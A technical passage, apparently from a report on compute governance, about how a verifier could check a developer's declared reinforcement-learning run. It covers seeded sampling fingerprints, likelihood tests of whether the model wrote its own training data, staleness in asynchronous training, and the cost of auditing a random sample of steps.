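A shared random seed gives a much stricter check. In *Token-DiFR*, one of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, the verifier uses the agreed seed to find the token it would have picked. The score is 0 if the provider recorded the same token, and otherwise it is the gap between the two tokens' totals in the Gumbel-max trick. In the near tie between "First" and "List", the re-run totals were −0.302 and −0.300, so the recorded "First" scored only 0.002. A token that the seed didn't favour would usually score far higher. The verifier limits extreme scores and averages the rest over many tokens.

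Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with up to 30 billion parameters. They measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, and counted only thresholds that would flag at most 1% of honest batches. The method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It typically needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits. It also worked despite the temperature adjustment that had defeated the average-surprisal test. The smallest changes were harder to detect in a mixture-of-experts model when the provider and the verifier used different hardware.

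Their other method, *Activation-DiFR*, is a fingerprint that compresses the model's internal state with a random projection. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, and it matched the accuracy of earlier fingerprints with 25–75% less data. It has the same gap as the other fingerprints. They recommend using both methods together for the highest confidence.

Seeds could also help to separate neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose, as an idealised case, that every token in a text is a choice between two options. One checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.500 and 0.500, and the next gives 0.507 and 0.493. The divergence is about 0.0001 nats per token, as before. With the same seed, the two checkpoints would choose differently about once in 140 tokens, or 28 times in a 4,000-token answer. With exact arithmetic, an answer from the claimed checkpoint would have no mismatches, so a single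 rollout would expose the wrong one. With ordinary software, even the right checkpoint could mismatch on up to 2% of tokens, or 80 in the same answer, which could hide the difference. Karvonen and colleagues' tests did not include a slightly older checkpoint.

A verifier can make up for a weak test by checking more rollouts. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider a company that runs language models for customers. If the company cheats on 10% of requests, and the test detects only 1% of the false answers but never flags an honest one, about 3,000 random checks will expose the cheating with 95% probability. The run described earlier generates more rollouts than that in six steps, at 512 per step. But the calculation depends on the test having no false alarms, and Guo and colleagues exclude cheating that requires extra computation. A prover trying to evade a treaty might be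 quite willing to do that computation.

### When the prover hides the rollouts

Suppose a company declares a dataset of 500,000 worked solutions and says contractors wrote them. The verifier suspects the solutions are rollouts from the model in training, filtered for correctness. The company has declared no seeds or fingerprints, so the verifier has only the text and the checkpoints.

The verifier could compute $z$ under the checkpoint from just before the model trained on the text. With this much data, the test would be extremely sensitive, since an average excess of only 0.01 nats per token would give a $z$ of 10 over a million tokens. The prover could therefore make the text fail an exact test of authorship by changing it very slightly, so the verifier must check whether the text is *closer* to this model's output than to that of other plausible sources. Several things can distort that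 comparison.

A model that has memorized a passage gives each next token a probability near 1. Both the surprisal and the entropy are then close to zero, so a passage written by a person looks like the model's own work. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the declared run helps if the model memorized the text during that run. For a contractor's solution, surprisal might exceed entropy by 0.3 nats per token before training and 0.02 afterwards, whereas for the model's own answer the gap would be almost zero even before training. The memorization test in proof-of-training-data uses the same kind of change. If the model memorized the passage in earlier training, the gap will be close to zero at both checkpoints, and the verifier will have to search the earlier training data for the passage.

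The comparison has to use the checkpoint from before the update. Training on a rewarded answer makes it more probable, so a later checkpoint may assign the answer a higher probability than the checkpoint that wrote it.

**Sibling models.** Models with a common origin write similar text. Radvand and colleagues tried to identify which of four models, including Llama 2 and its successor Llama 3, had written a text. They missed 10% of Llama 3's texts on one dataset and 14% on another, but at most 4% of any other model's. A real dispute could involve much closer models, such as two fine-tuned versions of one base model. A company may legitimately have used an older version to write its data, and an honestly collected web dataset may contain text that people generated with an earlier release.

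The verifier doesn't know the temperature or prompts that the prover used. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a verifier who assumed a temperature of 1 would expect an average surprisal of 0.50 nats per token, but would measure only 0.30 if the prover had sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The verifier might then conclude that something else wrote the text. It can try a range of temperatures, but it must then allow for the greater chance of a coincidental match.

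A missing prompt is harder to deal with. For example, the model may have written its answers after an instruction to imitate a hurried student, which the prover can delete from the dataset. Without that instruction, the answers will look more surprising than they were when the model wrote them. The verifier can guess at likely prompts, but there are far more possible prompts than temperatures.

**Filtering.** Discarding wrong answers changes the distribution only slightly. If half the model's answers to a question are correct, keeping only those doubles the probability of each, so the divergence from the model's original distribution is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, for the whole answer. For a 4,000-token answer, this is about 0.00017 nats per token. Even if the prover keeps only one answer in a hundred, the divergence is at most 4.6 nats per answer, or 0.0012 per token. Filtering therefore does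 little to hide that the model wrote the text. But these values are at least as large as the assumed difference between neighbouring checkpoints, so filtering could easily confuse a verifier about which checkpoint wrote it.

**Editing.** Rewriting the text disguises its source much more effectively. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to recognise which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk, then had another model rewrite the passages and tested the classifier again.

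| Change to the text | Correct model identified |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Translation into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% |
| Rewrite intended to avoid detection | 46.9% |
| Rewrite in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

Guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Armstrong let a detector return no answer when its confidence was low, but it still attributed 41% of the passages rewritten in the style of company filings to a single wrong source. A regulator who relied on such a result could accuse the wrong company.

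The detector still distinguished generated text from human text almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting. However, the human passages were extracts from company filings and the generated ones were summaries, so the detector may partly have learned to distinguish filings from summaries. Even a perfect detector of this type could disprove a claim that contractors wrote the data unaided, but not a claim that an older model wrote it.

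These experiments used classifiers trained on examples from each model, not the likelihood test. A verifier with the exact checkpoint has more information than those classifiers, but the likelihood test also depends on exact wording, so paraphrasing should weaken it too. Paraphrasing has a drawback for the prover, since the text is no longer a sample from the policy and any training on it is off-policy.

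**Low-entropy text.** Some text is so predictable that any competent model would write nearly the same thing. After "2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 =", most models will put almost all their probability on 77, so that token is almost no evidence of which model wrote the text. In Radvand and colleagues' tests, the larger model, Qwen with 32 billion parameters, was easy to recognise from its news articles and stories, but they identified only 72% of its continuations of factual Wikipedia paragraphs. Developers often use reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, which contain many predictable steps. A verifier would do better to focus on the places where several continuations are plausible, such as the order of the argument or the names of variables.

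### Detectors applied to training data

Recent work has applied detectors to training data, but mostly to prevent *model collapse* rather than to test whether the model in training wrote the data. Model collapse is the decline that can occur when developers repeatedly train models on generated text. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) uses a detector on training sets that mix human text with the output of earlier generations of a model. *SynthSentry* (2026) also addresses detecting synthetic text in language-model training data.

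Armstrong comes closest to the regulator's situation. In a separate experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote 160 passages, trained on 80 of them, and repeated the process twice. In some runs, a source classifier chose which passages to keep. Armstrong studied whether this choice affected the model's later quality, but did not test whether a verifier could tell from the 80 passages that the model in training had written them.

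To test this directly, experimenters would train several models on datasets all labelled "written by contractors". Some would really come from contractors, and others from an older model, a sibling or the model in training. The experimenters would give the verifier the text and the checkpoints, let the prover edit the text, and count both missed rollouts and false accusations. Until someone publishes these error rates, a suspicious likelihood score is better used as a reason to ask for drafts, payment records or the program that generated the data than as proof of undeclared reinforcement learning.

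## Runs in which data generation and training happen at different times

To test whether the declared checkpoint generated a rollout, the verifier must know which checkpoint to test. If training stops while the model generates text, the only candidate is the checkpoint that the next update starts from. In most large runs, some machines generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights, so a rollout may be several updates old by the time the model trains on it.

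### Generators and a trainer

Researchers call this an *actor-learner* arrangement. The actors, or *generators*, hold copies of the policy and produce rollouts. The learner, or *trainer*, takes finished rollouts from a queue, updates the weights and sends them to the generators. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) cites IMPALA, a 2018 system for training agents on video games, as a forerunner.

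Developers use the arrangement because some rollouts take much longer than others. *MOLT* (2026), which describes a framework for training agents, gives the example of one episode that finishes in seconds while another waits minutes for a tool. If generation and training took turns, every machine would wait for the slowest rollout. Chen, Wen and Patel write in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (2026) that taking turns wastes too much computation to be practical at scale. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Cursor's coding agent as "highly asynchronous".

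Many systems even change the generators' weights in the middle of a rollout. In PipelineRL, the generators pause briefly after each update, load the new weights and continue their unfinished answers. On 128 GPUs, a 7-billion-parameter model reached the same reward about twice as fast as with the fastest stable setup that alternated between generation and training. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) trained a 106-billion-parameter model on 60 machines, using 44 to generate rollouts and 16 to train. Each step took about 25 minutes with mid-rollout weight changes and more than twice as long without them.

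*Staleness* is the number of updates between generating a token and training on it. If version 7 of the weights produced the token and the update starts from version 10, the staleness is 3. Strictly on-policy training has a staleness of 0. Piché and colleagues estimate the maximum by dividing the longest rollout's duration by the time between updates and rounding up. With an update every five minutes, the first token of a 40-minute rollout would have a staleness of 8, and the last token would have much less.

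### From a chain to a graph

In ordinary training, each checkpoint depends only on the previous one and a batch of data, so the transcript is a chain. With separate generators it becomes a graph. Take a run with two generators, A and B, and three updates:

1. Both generators load the starting weights, $\theta_0$. A finishes a short rollout, A1, and the trainer uses it to turn $\theta_0$ into $\theta_1$. Meanwhile A writes A2, still with $\theta_0$, and B works on a long rollout, B1.
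2. Both generators load $\theta_1$. A starts A3, and B continues B1 from the middle. The trainer uses A2, now one update old, to turn $\theta_1$ into $\theta_2$.
3. The trainer uses A3 and B1 to turn $\theta_2$ into $\theta_3$. A3 is one update old. The first half of B1 is two updates old and the second half is one.

In a graph of these dependencies, $\theta_3$ has incoming arrows from $\theta_2$, A3 and B1. A3 has an incoming arrow from $\theta_1$, and B1 has incoming arrows from $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. A verifier who only replays the third update needs $\theta_2$ and the recorded text. To check where the text came from, the verifier also needs $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$.

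Developers often discard these older versions. In INTELLECT-2, the servers that passed weights to the generators kept only the last five checkpoints. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, calls it infeasible to keep a long history of checkpoints during training. Its developers would have needed the old versions at hand for every batch, but a verifier can fetch a few from storage later. Miahi and Belilovsky can also rebuild each version of the 16-bit weights exactly from the previous one with a patch about 1% of the size of the full weights.

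### What the record must add

A verifier needs a record of which model version produced each token. GLM-5's developers log the list of versions used for each answer, which is enough to discard old answers but doesn't show where one version stopped and the next began. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that logs the version for every token.

Even that may not be enough for an exact check. While generating, a model stores intermediate results for the text so far in a *KV cache*. PipelineRL keeps this cache when the weights change, as does the system in *Olmo 3* (2025), which reports up to four times the throughput from changing weights this way. The new weights then compute the next token using results from the old weights, so no single checkpoint gives exactly the same probabilities. Piché and colleagues found that this has only a small effect on the probabilities, so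 it does little harm to training. However, a verifier who wants an exact match has to repeat the switch at the same token with the same cache. In the version of the slime framework that Chen and colleagues tested, the generator discards the cache and recomputes it with the new weights, so the verifier can check each part of the answer with the weights that generated it.

A dishonest prover who knows the random seed could also work out how an answer would continue under the old and new weights, then time the switch to get the preferred text. A log of when each generator loads new weights would restrict this, because each switch affects every answer the generator is writing at that moment.

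Arrival order matters because the trainer typically takes whichever rollouts finish first. The Solar Open 2 report warns that short answers arrive first at the start of a run, so the model could learn a false link between length and reward. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the generators started more rollouts than necessary and discarded the unfinished ones once the batch was full, which removed 60% of all rollouts started. A verifier can't recompute this selection because it depends on how fast each machine ran. If the prover commits to each rollout when it finishes, the log fixes the declared order, but the prover could still hold back a finished rollout and blame a slow machine.

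The record must therefore include the queue's selection rule, the outcome of every rollout started (used, discarded or unfinished), and the reason for each discard. GLM-5's developers exclude answers that failed because the coding environment crashed, and if more than half the group remains, they fill the gaps by repeating valid answers. A prover could falsely report a crash to remove an unwanted answer and give another one double weight.

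To resume a run from a checkpoint, a verifier also needs more than the weights and optimizer state. At each save point, the system in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) stores the unused rollouts, its place in the prompt data and the version information before it saves the model. For agents, the verifier would also need the state of the environment. Chen and colleagues describe coding rollouts that resume under new weights in a workspace that still contains the old policy's unfinished edits.

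### Importance ratios and truncation

Old rollouts contain tokens in the proportions that the old policy preferred. As explained earlier, the trainer corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by a ratio, called the *importance ratio*:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the token, $h_t$ is the text before it, $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy and $\mu$ is the policy that sampled the token. Suppose $\mu$ chose "First" with probability 0.2 and "List" with probability 0.8, while $\pi_\theta$ would choose them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The ratios of the current probability to the old one are 1.5 for "First" and 0.875 for "List". When each sampled token is weighted by its ratio, "First" counts for 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 on average and "List" for 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, as if $\pi_\theta$ had sampled them.

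The exact correction for a whole answer multiplies the ratios of all its tokens, and the product can become enormous. With 4,000 tokens and a ratio of 1.01 for each, it is about $10^{17}$. Many systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio only, which is an approximation. Even a single ratio can be very large if the old policy thought the token unlikely, so developers limit it. *Truncation* replaces a ratio above a limit $c$ with $c$ itself:

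$$\bar\rho_t = \min(c, \rho_t)$$

This introduces some bias but stops a few tokens from dominating the update. Piché and colleagues use $c = 5$. *Motif 3* (2026) also raises very small ratios to 0.2. Senghaas and colleagues instead mask, or ignore, tokens whose ratios fall outside 0.5 to 5.

| Original ratio | Piché and colleagues | *Motif 3* | Senghaas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
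| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

A prover who misreports the sampling probability $\mu$ can change the update without altering the text or the rewards. Reporting 0.1 instead of 0.2 doubles a token's weight, unless truncation or masking applies. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) recommends storing $\mu$ with the rollout, because recomputing it later may give a different value. The verifier can still check the stored value approximately by running the declared model version over the text.

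Systems also differ in which weights they use to compute the ratio's denominator. In INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues used the trainer's weights at the start of the training step, not the older weights that generated the answers, so their ratios didn't correct for the delay between generation and training. The update rule in the record has to specify which weights to use.

### Off-policy data from current weights

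As noted earlier, differences between the generation and training software make even rollouts with a staleness of 0 slightly off-policy. Like Li, Zhou and Lan, Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, separate this effect from staleness. They split the ratio in two:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

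Both $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ use the old weights, but the first comes from the generation software and the second from the training software. Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.200, the training software gives it 0.210 with the same weights, and the current weights give it 0.231. The total ratio is 1.155, which is the product of a factor of 1.05 from the difference in software and a factor of 1.10 from the weight updates. If the generator already had the current weights, the update factor would be 1, but the software factor would still be 1.05.

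The generator may use lower-precision weights than the trainer. Chen and colleagues describe it as common to generate with 8-bit weights and train with 16-bit ones. The record must then include the conversion procedure so that the verifier can make the same 8-bit copy.

Because of this mismatch, any rule that defines on-policy training by exact probabilities would have a loophole. Almost no current system would meet the definition, so a developer could generate every rollout from the latest weights and still truthfully deny doing on-policy training. A workable rule has to define on-policy training by the version of the weights and treat a converted copy as the same version.

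### Validating rollouts before or after training

In INTELLECT-2, the trainer read only rollouts that the validators had already accepted. Sending new weights to the generators took about 14 minutes on average, while validation typically took less than one minute. To allow for this delay, the trainer used rollouts from at least two steps earlier. In preliminary tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four steps gave the same rewards as alternating between generation and training.

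The grail network validates rollouts one six-minute window after the miners generate them, while the trainer is already using them:

| Window | Miners | Trainer | Validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate batch 1 | | |
| 2 | Generate batch 2 | Trains on batch 1 | Check batch 1 |
| 3 | Generate batch 3 | Trains on batch 2 | Check batch 2 |

False rollouts in batch 1 can therefore affect the model before a validator detects them. Templar Research argues that a cheat could influence only one window, because the network penalises miners as soon as it catches them, and reports that this didn't destabilise learning in its experiments.

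That may be sufficient for a network that pays honest miners and bans dishonest ones. But banning a miner doesn't remove the effect of its false data from the weights, and all later rollouts and checkpoints depend on those weights. Stable learning is also weak evidence of safety, because an attack that teaches one narrow behaviour could leave the average reward unchanged. A verifier certifying such a run would have to wait for the checks to finish and, if one failed, require the prover to return to the last checkpoint before the false data was used.

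### Checks on the machines that train

The trainer may consist of many machines whose operators don't trust one another. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) addresses training in which each worker holds only some of the model's layers. A worker passes its results to the workers with the next layers and later receives gradients back, so one dishonest worker can corrupt the whole update.

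SENTINEL places trusted nodes between the groups of layers. Each node keeps a running average of the values that pass through it and flags a worker whose output deviates too far from that average, without repeating the computation. The tested attacks included random values, reversed signs and old results sent in place of new ones. The system trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with up to 176 workers, and its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was typically above 90%. Weak attacks sometimes escaped detection but did less damage.

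A verifier could use these checks during the run, instead of afterwards, to identify which machine corrupted an update. The checks don't establish where the rollouts came from, because a human-written answer labelled as a rollout would produce normal values in every layer. The method also assumes that honest parties run the first and last layers and that most workers at each stage are honest, but a regulator usually has to verify a single developer who controls all the machines.

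### Stating a staleness limit

Developers already limit staleness to keep training stable, but they measure it in different ways.

| System | Limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) | Generators at most one step behind the latest weights | Early tokens of a long answer |
| Senghaas and colleagues | At most eight versions per answer | Time in the queue after the answer is complete |
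| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | A minimum share of fresh tokens | A minority of very old tokens |
| *GLM-5* | A maximum age for the oldest version in the answer | Nothing, if the version log is accurate |

Time in the queue can add a lot to a rollout's staleness. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures queue staleness separately from the staleness that builds up during generation, and finds that queue staleness rises when finished rollouts pile up.

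A legal limit on staleness should apply to every token, measured from when the token is sampled to when it is used for training. Suppose version 90 of the model generated the first 1,000 tokens of an answer, version 97 generated the other 3,000, and the update starts from version 100. The average staleness is 4.75 versions, but the oldest tokens are 10 versions old. The limit should also be counted in individual updates, because one "step" can contain several. INTELLECT-2 used rollouts from two steps earlier, and each step contained eight updates, so its data was at least 16 updates old.

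To certify that a run was nearly on-policy, a developer must show that its data did not exceed a maximum age. A ban on on-policy training needs a minimum age instead, above which data no longer counts as on-policy. If that age were 16 updates, a developer could comply by leaving every rollout in the queue for 17, and the model might still learn well. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and Guo, 2026) reports effective training with data more than 400 updates old and no importance ratios. Its method beat GRPO with importance ratios on competition mathematics, and it matched a published coding model while using a third as many rollouts.

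A minimum age for training data limits how often the model can learn from its own improvements. If data must be at least $K$ updates old, text written by one version of the model can't affect the weights until $K+1$ updates later, so a run of $N$ updates allows at most $N/(K+1)$ rounds of feedback, rounded down. For a run of 1,000 updates, a minimum age of 16 allows 58 rounds and a minimum age of 400 allows two. A regulator could limit these rounds directly by capping the number of times any path through the graph goes from weights to text and back. Even a limit of one round would still allow some of the benefit, since Lanchantin and colleagues got more than half of the improvement in mathematics from answers that the starting model wrote.

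Counting updates has a weakness of its own. A developer could replace one update with ten smaller ones, which would make the data ten times as old on paper although the policy had changed by about the same amount. *FlashREINFORCE* therefore distinguishes *policy lag*, the age in updates, from *policy drift*, the difference between the two policies' token probabilities. One way to estimate drift is the *effective sample size*, calculated from the importance ratios $w_i$ of $N$ samples:

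$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four ratios of 1 give an ESS of 1, as on-policy data would, while ratios of 5, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.57. In PipelineRL, some tokens were about 49 updates old, yet the ESS was similar to that of a run that made only eight updates per round of generation. A ban could therefore treat data as fresh if few updates have been made since it was generated, or if the current policy gives it probabilities close to those it was generated with.

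Commitments can establish a minimum age for a rollout without testing which model generated it. If the prover committed to a rollout before version 601 existed, an update that starts from version 1,000 and trains on that rollout is using text at least 400 updates old. This fails if the prover secretly trained a copy ahead of the declared run and used that copy to generate the text.

A commitment can't establish a text's maximum age, because the prover may have generated the text long before committing to it. But suppose the verifier releases a random number after the prover commits to a version, and the rollout's seed comes from that number. If exact replay with that version gives the recorded text, the prover can't have generated it before the number was released. With ordinary software, the verifier has to compare likelihoods instead. That test often can't separate neighbouring versions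 on a single answer, but it should separate versions 400 updates apart much more easily.

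## What it costs to check a sample of the steps

Checking every recorded step could take nearly as much computation as the run itself, so a verifier will usually check a random sample. The audit then requires the computation for checking one step multiplied by the number of steps checked, plus whatever resources the prover uses to keep the run checkable.

### The cost of checking one step

The cost of checking one reinforcement-learning step has up to four parts:

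$$C = G + S + E + U$$

- $G$ is the cost of regenerating the rollouts.
- $S$ is the cost of scoring the recorded rollouts, which means running the declared policy over them once to see how probable each token was.
- $E$ is the cost of recomputing the rewards and the replies from tools or environments.
- $U$ is the cost of repeating the update.

For ordinary training on fixed data, only $U$ applies. In reinforcement learning, a verifier who regenerates the rollouts exactly doesn't need to score them, so an audit normally includes either $G$ or $S$.

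Scoring text takes much less chip time than generating it, because a model has to generate text one token at a time. As Ong and colleagues explain, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, and spends most of its time waiting for them. When the text already exists, the chip can process all the tokens together and read the weights once.

Suppose a model has 32 billion parameters and its weights take up 62 GB, as in INTELLECT-2. According to *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the H800 chip reads 3.35 TB per second and performs up to 989.5 trillion operations per second. Generating each token requires reading all the weights, which takes 18.5 milliseconds, so a single 4,000-token answer takes at least 74 seconds. Scoring that answer takes about two operations per parameter per token, or a quarter of a second at the chip's top speed.

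The gap shrinks when chips generate many answers together, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them. With 64 answers at once, generation takes a little over one second of chip time per answer, or four to five times as long as scoring. This estimate ignores the memory traffic for each answer's own intermediate results. Batching probably explains why the speedups mentioned earlier range from 3 to 100 times. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) recorded a stretch of a coding agent's training in which 97% of the tokens were existing text, and reading them took 26% of the time. The other 3% were newly written and took the remaining 74% of the time, or about 80 times as long per token.

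### How much of a run goes into generation

Jaghouar and colleagues give the ratio of training to generation compute in INTELLECT-2 as about 1:4 in one place and 1:4.5 in another. The ratio probably includes discarded rollouts, or measures the capacity of the chips instead of the operations they performed, because the tokens that the model trained on can't account for it alone. A training step does about three times as much arithmetic per token as a forward pass, so if the trainer used every token once, generation would need only a third as much arithmetic as training.

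GPU time is a better measure of cost, since a chip costs money even while it waits for memory. The table gives estimates for agents that use tools to fix software problems. It leaves out the time that training GPUs sat idle in the runs by Chen and colleagues.

| Run | Model | GPU time for generation, per hour of training |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 192 GPUs generating and 64 training | Qwen3-235B | 4.3 hours |
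| Chen and colleagues, 128 GPUs for each | GLM-5 | 3.8 hours |
| Gao and colleagues, 32 GPUs doing both in turn | Qwen3-8B | 2.3 hours |
| *PEARL*, 16 to 32 GPUs generating and 8 training | Qwen3-8B | 11 to 18 hours |

The ratio depends on both the task and how the developer sets up the run. In the PEARL experiments, raising the number of generating GPUs from 16 to 24 cut the rollout time by only 10%, so the extra GPUs mostly added cost. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that rollouts took about 95% of the elapsed time in its agent training. By contrast, the baseline run in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) spent 10.2 hours on updates and 7.5 hours waiting for rollouts and rewards. The two overlapped, so the waiting time may understate the time spent on generation. A ratio of 4 is a reasonable starting point, but an auditor would need to measure it for each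 run.

### How many steps to check

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the steps is false and the verifier picks a step at random. The step is honest with probability $1-f$. If the verifier picks $k$ steps independently, they are all honest with probability $(1-f)^k$, so the chance of finding at least one false step is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^k$$

The verifier needs 299 checks to have a 95% chance of detecting a false step if 1% of the steps are false, and 29 if 10% are. These numbers don't depend on the length of the run, so sampling works best for long runs with many false steps.

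In practice a verifier wouldn't check the same step twice. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, give the exact formula for this case. If $m$ of $N$ steps are false, then

$$P = 1-\binom{N-m}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}$$

If 10 of 1,000 steps are false, checking 258 different steps gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But if only one step is false, the chance of finding it equals the share of steps checked. An audit of 299 steps would miss it about 70% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require checking 950 steps.

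Both formulas assume that a check always detects a false step. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs 598 independent checks at $f$ = 1% instead of 299. Checks can also raise false alarms. If an honest step fails its check one time in a thousand, an audit of 299 steps will flag an honest run 26% of the time, so the verifier needs a way to investigate failures before accusing anyone.

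A verifier can try to improve on random sampling by concentrating on suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by unusual changes in the loss and the size of the weight update, and took most of their sample from the top 15%. When the false steps used four times the declared learning rate, this reduced the time for a complete audit by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the prover had instead skipped updates, the ranking didn't pick out the false steps, and the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling. The researchers chose the sample sizes knowing which steps were false, which a real verifier wouldn't know. They also didn't test reinforcement learning, where a prover might use false rollouts that leave the loss and update size looking normal.

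### A worked audit of 1,000 steps

Consider a run of 1,000 steps on mathematics problems, with 512 rollouts per step as in the record described earlier. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Repeating the update for one step costs 1 unit of GPU time, and generating its rollouts costs 4. The whole run therefore costs 5,000 units.
- The trainer uses every rollout once, and the policy at the start of the step generated all of them.
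- Scoring costs a third of a unit, since it is a forward pass over the tokens used in the update.
- A program compares final answers with an answer key, at negligible cost.
- The prover has kept the policy and optimizer state from the start of every step.
- The verifier has the same kind of chips, selects steps only after the prover has committed to the record, and always recognises a false step.

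Checking a step then takes 5 units with full regeneration and 1.33 with scoring. Both figures include the repeated update. The table shows the resources needed for an audit with a 95% chance of detection, as a share of those used by the run.

| False steps | Steps checked | With regeneration | With scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the run | 29 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| 1% of the run | 299 | 29.9% | 8.0% |
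| A single step | 950 | 95.0% | 25.3% |

The cheaper audit provides equally strong evidence if the arithmetic is exact and the seeds were assigned, and weaker evidence otherwise.

Scoring's advantage over full regeneration grows when generation takes up more of the run. At 18 units of generation per unit of training, the highest estimate from PEARL, auditing 299 steps by scoring would take 2.1% of the run's compute, while full regeneration would still take 29.9%. Discarded rollouts reduce that advantage. If the trainer used only a quarter of the rollouts and the verifier scored the discarded ones too, the compute for scoring in the original example would rise from 8% of the run's total to 14%.

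Shavit argues that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. A 1% overhead would allow 37 checks by scoring, which would have a 98% chance of detecting cheating on 10% of the steps, but only a 31% chance of detecting cheating on 1% of them. The verifier also needs enough chips to finish in a reasonable time. If its cluster were a tenth the size of the prover's, the 8% audit would take 80% as long as the original run.

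### Storage and longer replays

Keeping the policy and optimizer state for every step takes a lot of space. Suppose the model has 32 billion parameters, and training stores a full-precision copy of each weight and two running averages for it, at 4 bytes per number. One checkpoint is then 384 GB, and 1,000 of them take up 384 TB. The prover has to keep them all, because it doesn't know in advance which steps the verifier will pick.

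The prover can save space by keeping a full checkpoint only every ten steps. To reach a step in between, the verifier loads the previous checkpoint and repeats the updates from there, using the recorded rollouts. The verifier could also select whole blocks of ten steps, which avoids the extra replay but makes the audit easier to evade:

| Audit | Storage for checkpoints | Cost, as a share of the run | Chance of catching 10 false steps in 10 different blocks | Chance of catching 10 false steps in one block |
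|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 separate steps, with a checkpoint at every step | 384 TB | 8% | 97% | 97% |
| 299 separate steps, with a checkpoint every 10 steps | 38 TB | about 17% | At least 97% | At least 97% |
| 30 blocks of 10 steps, with a checkpoint every 10 steps | 38 TB | 8% | 98% | 30% |

The second row assumes the verifier combines overlapping replays. Repeating the updates separately for each selected step would raise the figure to about 35%. Both rows with sparse checkpoints also assume exact arithmetic, so that hashes can confirm the weights between checkpoints. Selecting blocks is a poor way to detect a short burst of cheating, because a prover who knows where the blocks begin would put all its false steps in one of them.

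One compromise is to store the policy at every step but the optimizer state only occasionally. Scoring rollouts requires only the policy, and with the patches that Miahi and Belilovsky describe, 1,000 versions of the 16-bit weights might fit in about 0.7 TB. The verifier could then check the origin of the text with few resources by scoring rollouts from steps throughout the run, and repeat the updates only in selected blocks. False updates confined to one block would remain hard to find.

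Frequent checkpoints also take time to load and verify. For a modelled run of a million updates, *OVIG* estimates that a five-member committee would need 67 hours to audit 1% of the run with a checkpoint at every update, but less than one hour with a checkpoint every 2,000 updates. The committee repeats about the same number of updates in both cases. *OVIG* therefore recommends the widest spacing that still meets the security requirements.

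ReplayAudit found that repeating one training step of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 3.6 seconds, while restoring a checkpoint took about 0.1 seconds. The checkpoints were small because the system trained only a small set of added weights. Loading should also take much less time than replay in a run like INTELLECT-2. At 10 GB per second, a 384 GB checkpoint would load in 38 seconds, while the trainer needed about 22 minutes for the updates in each step.

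Xia and colleagues also ran an audit in which checking a few steps required replaying many more. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five, and planted false records. The verifier found a false record at the eighth step it checked, after replaying 34 steps. Some replays overlapped, and others were needed to check the loss at the preceding step. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

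### What the reported savings leave out

The largest speedups reported for verification usually cover only part of the work. INTELLECT-2's speedup of up to 100 times compares checking a rollout with generating it. If scoring in the worked audit took 100 times less compute than generation, checking a step would take 1.04 units instead of 5. That is less than a fivefold reduction, because the verifier would still have to repeat the update.

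INTELLECT-2 and Templar Research's grail network avoid that work because they trust the central trainer, so their checking speeds don't indicate how much work it would take to audit the developer.

TOPLOC's fingerprints save space but don't make validation faster. In a comparison by Ong and colleagues, validation took 81 milliseconds whether it used the fingerprints or the model's full internal states, because the time goes into running the model over the text.

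The overheads reported for *OVIG* and Training Witnesses are for training on data supplied to the trainer, so they don't include the work of checking where rollouts came from.

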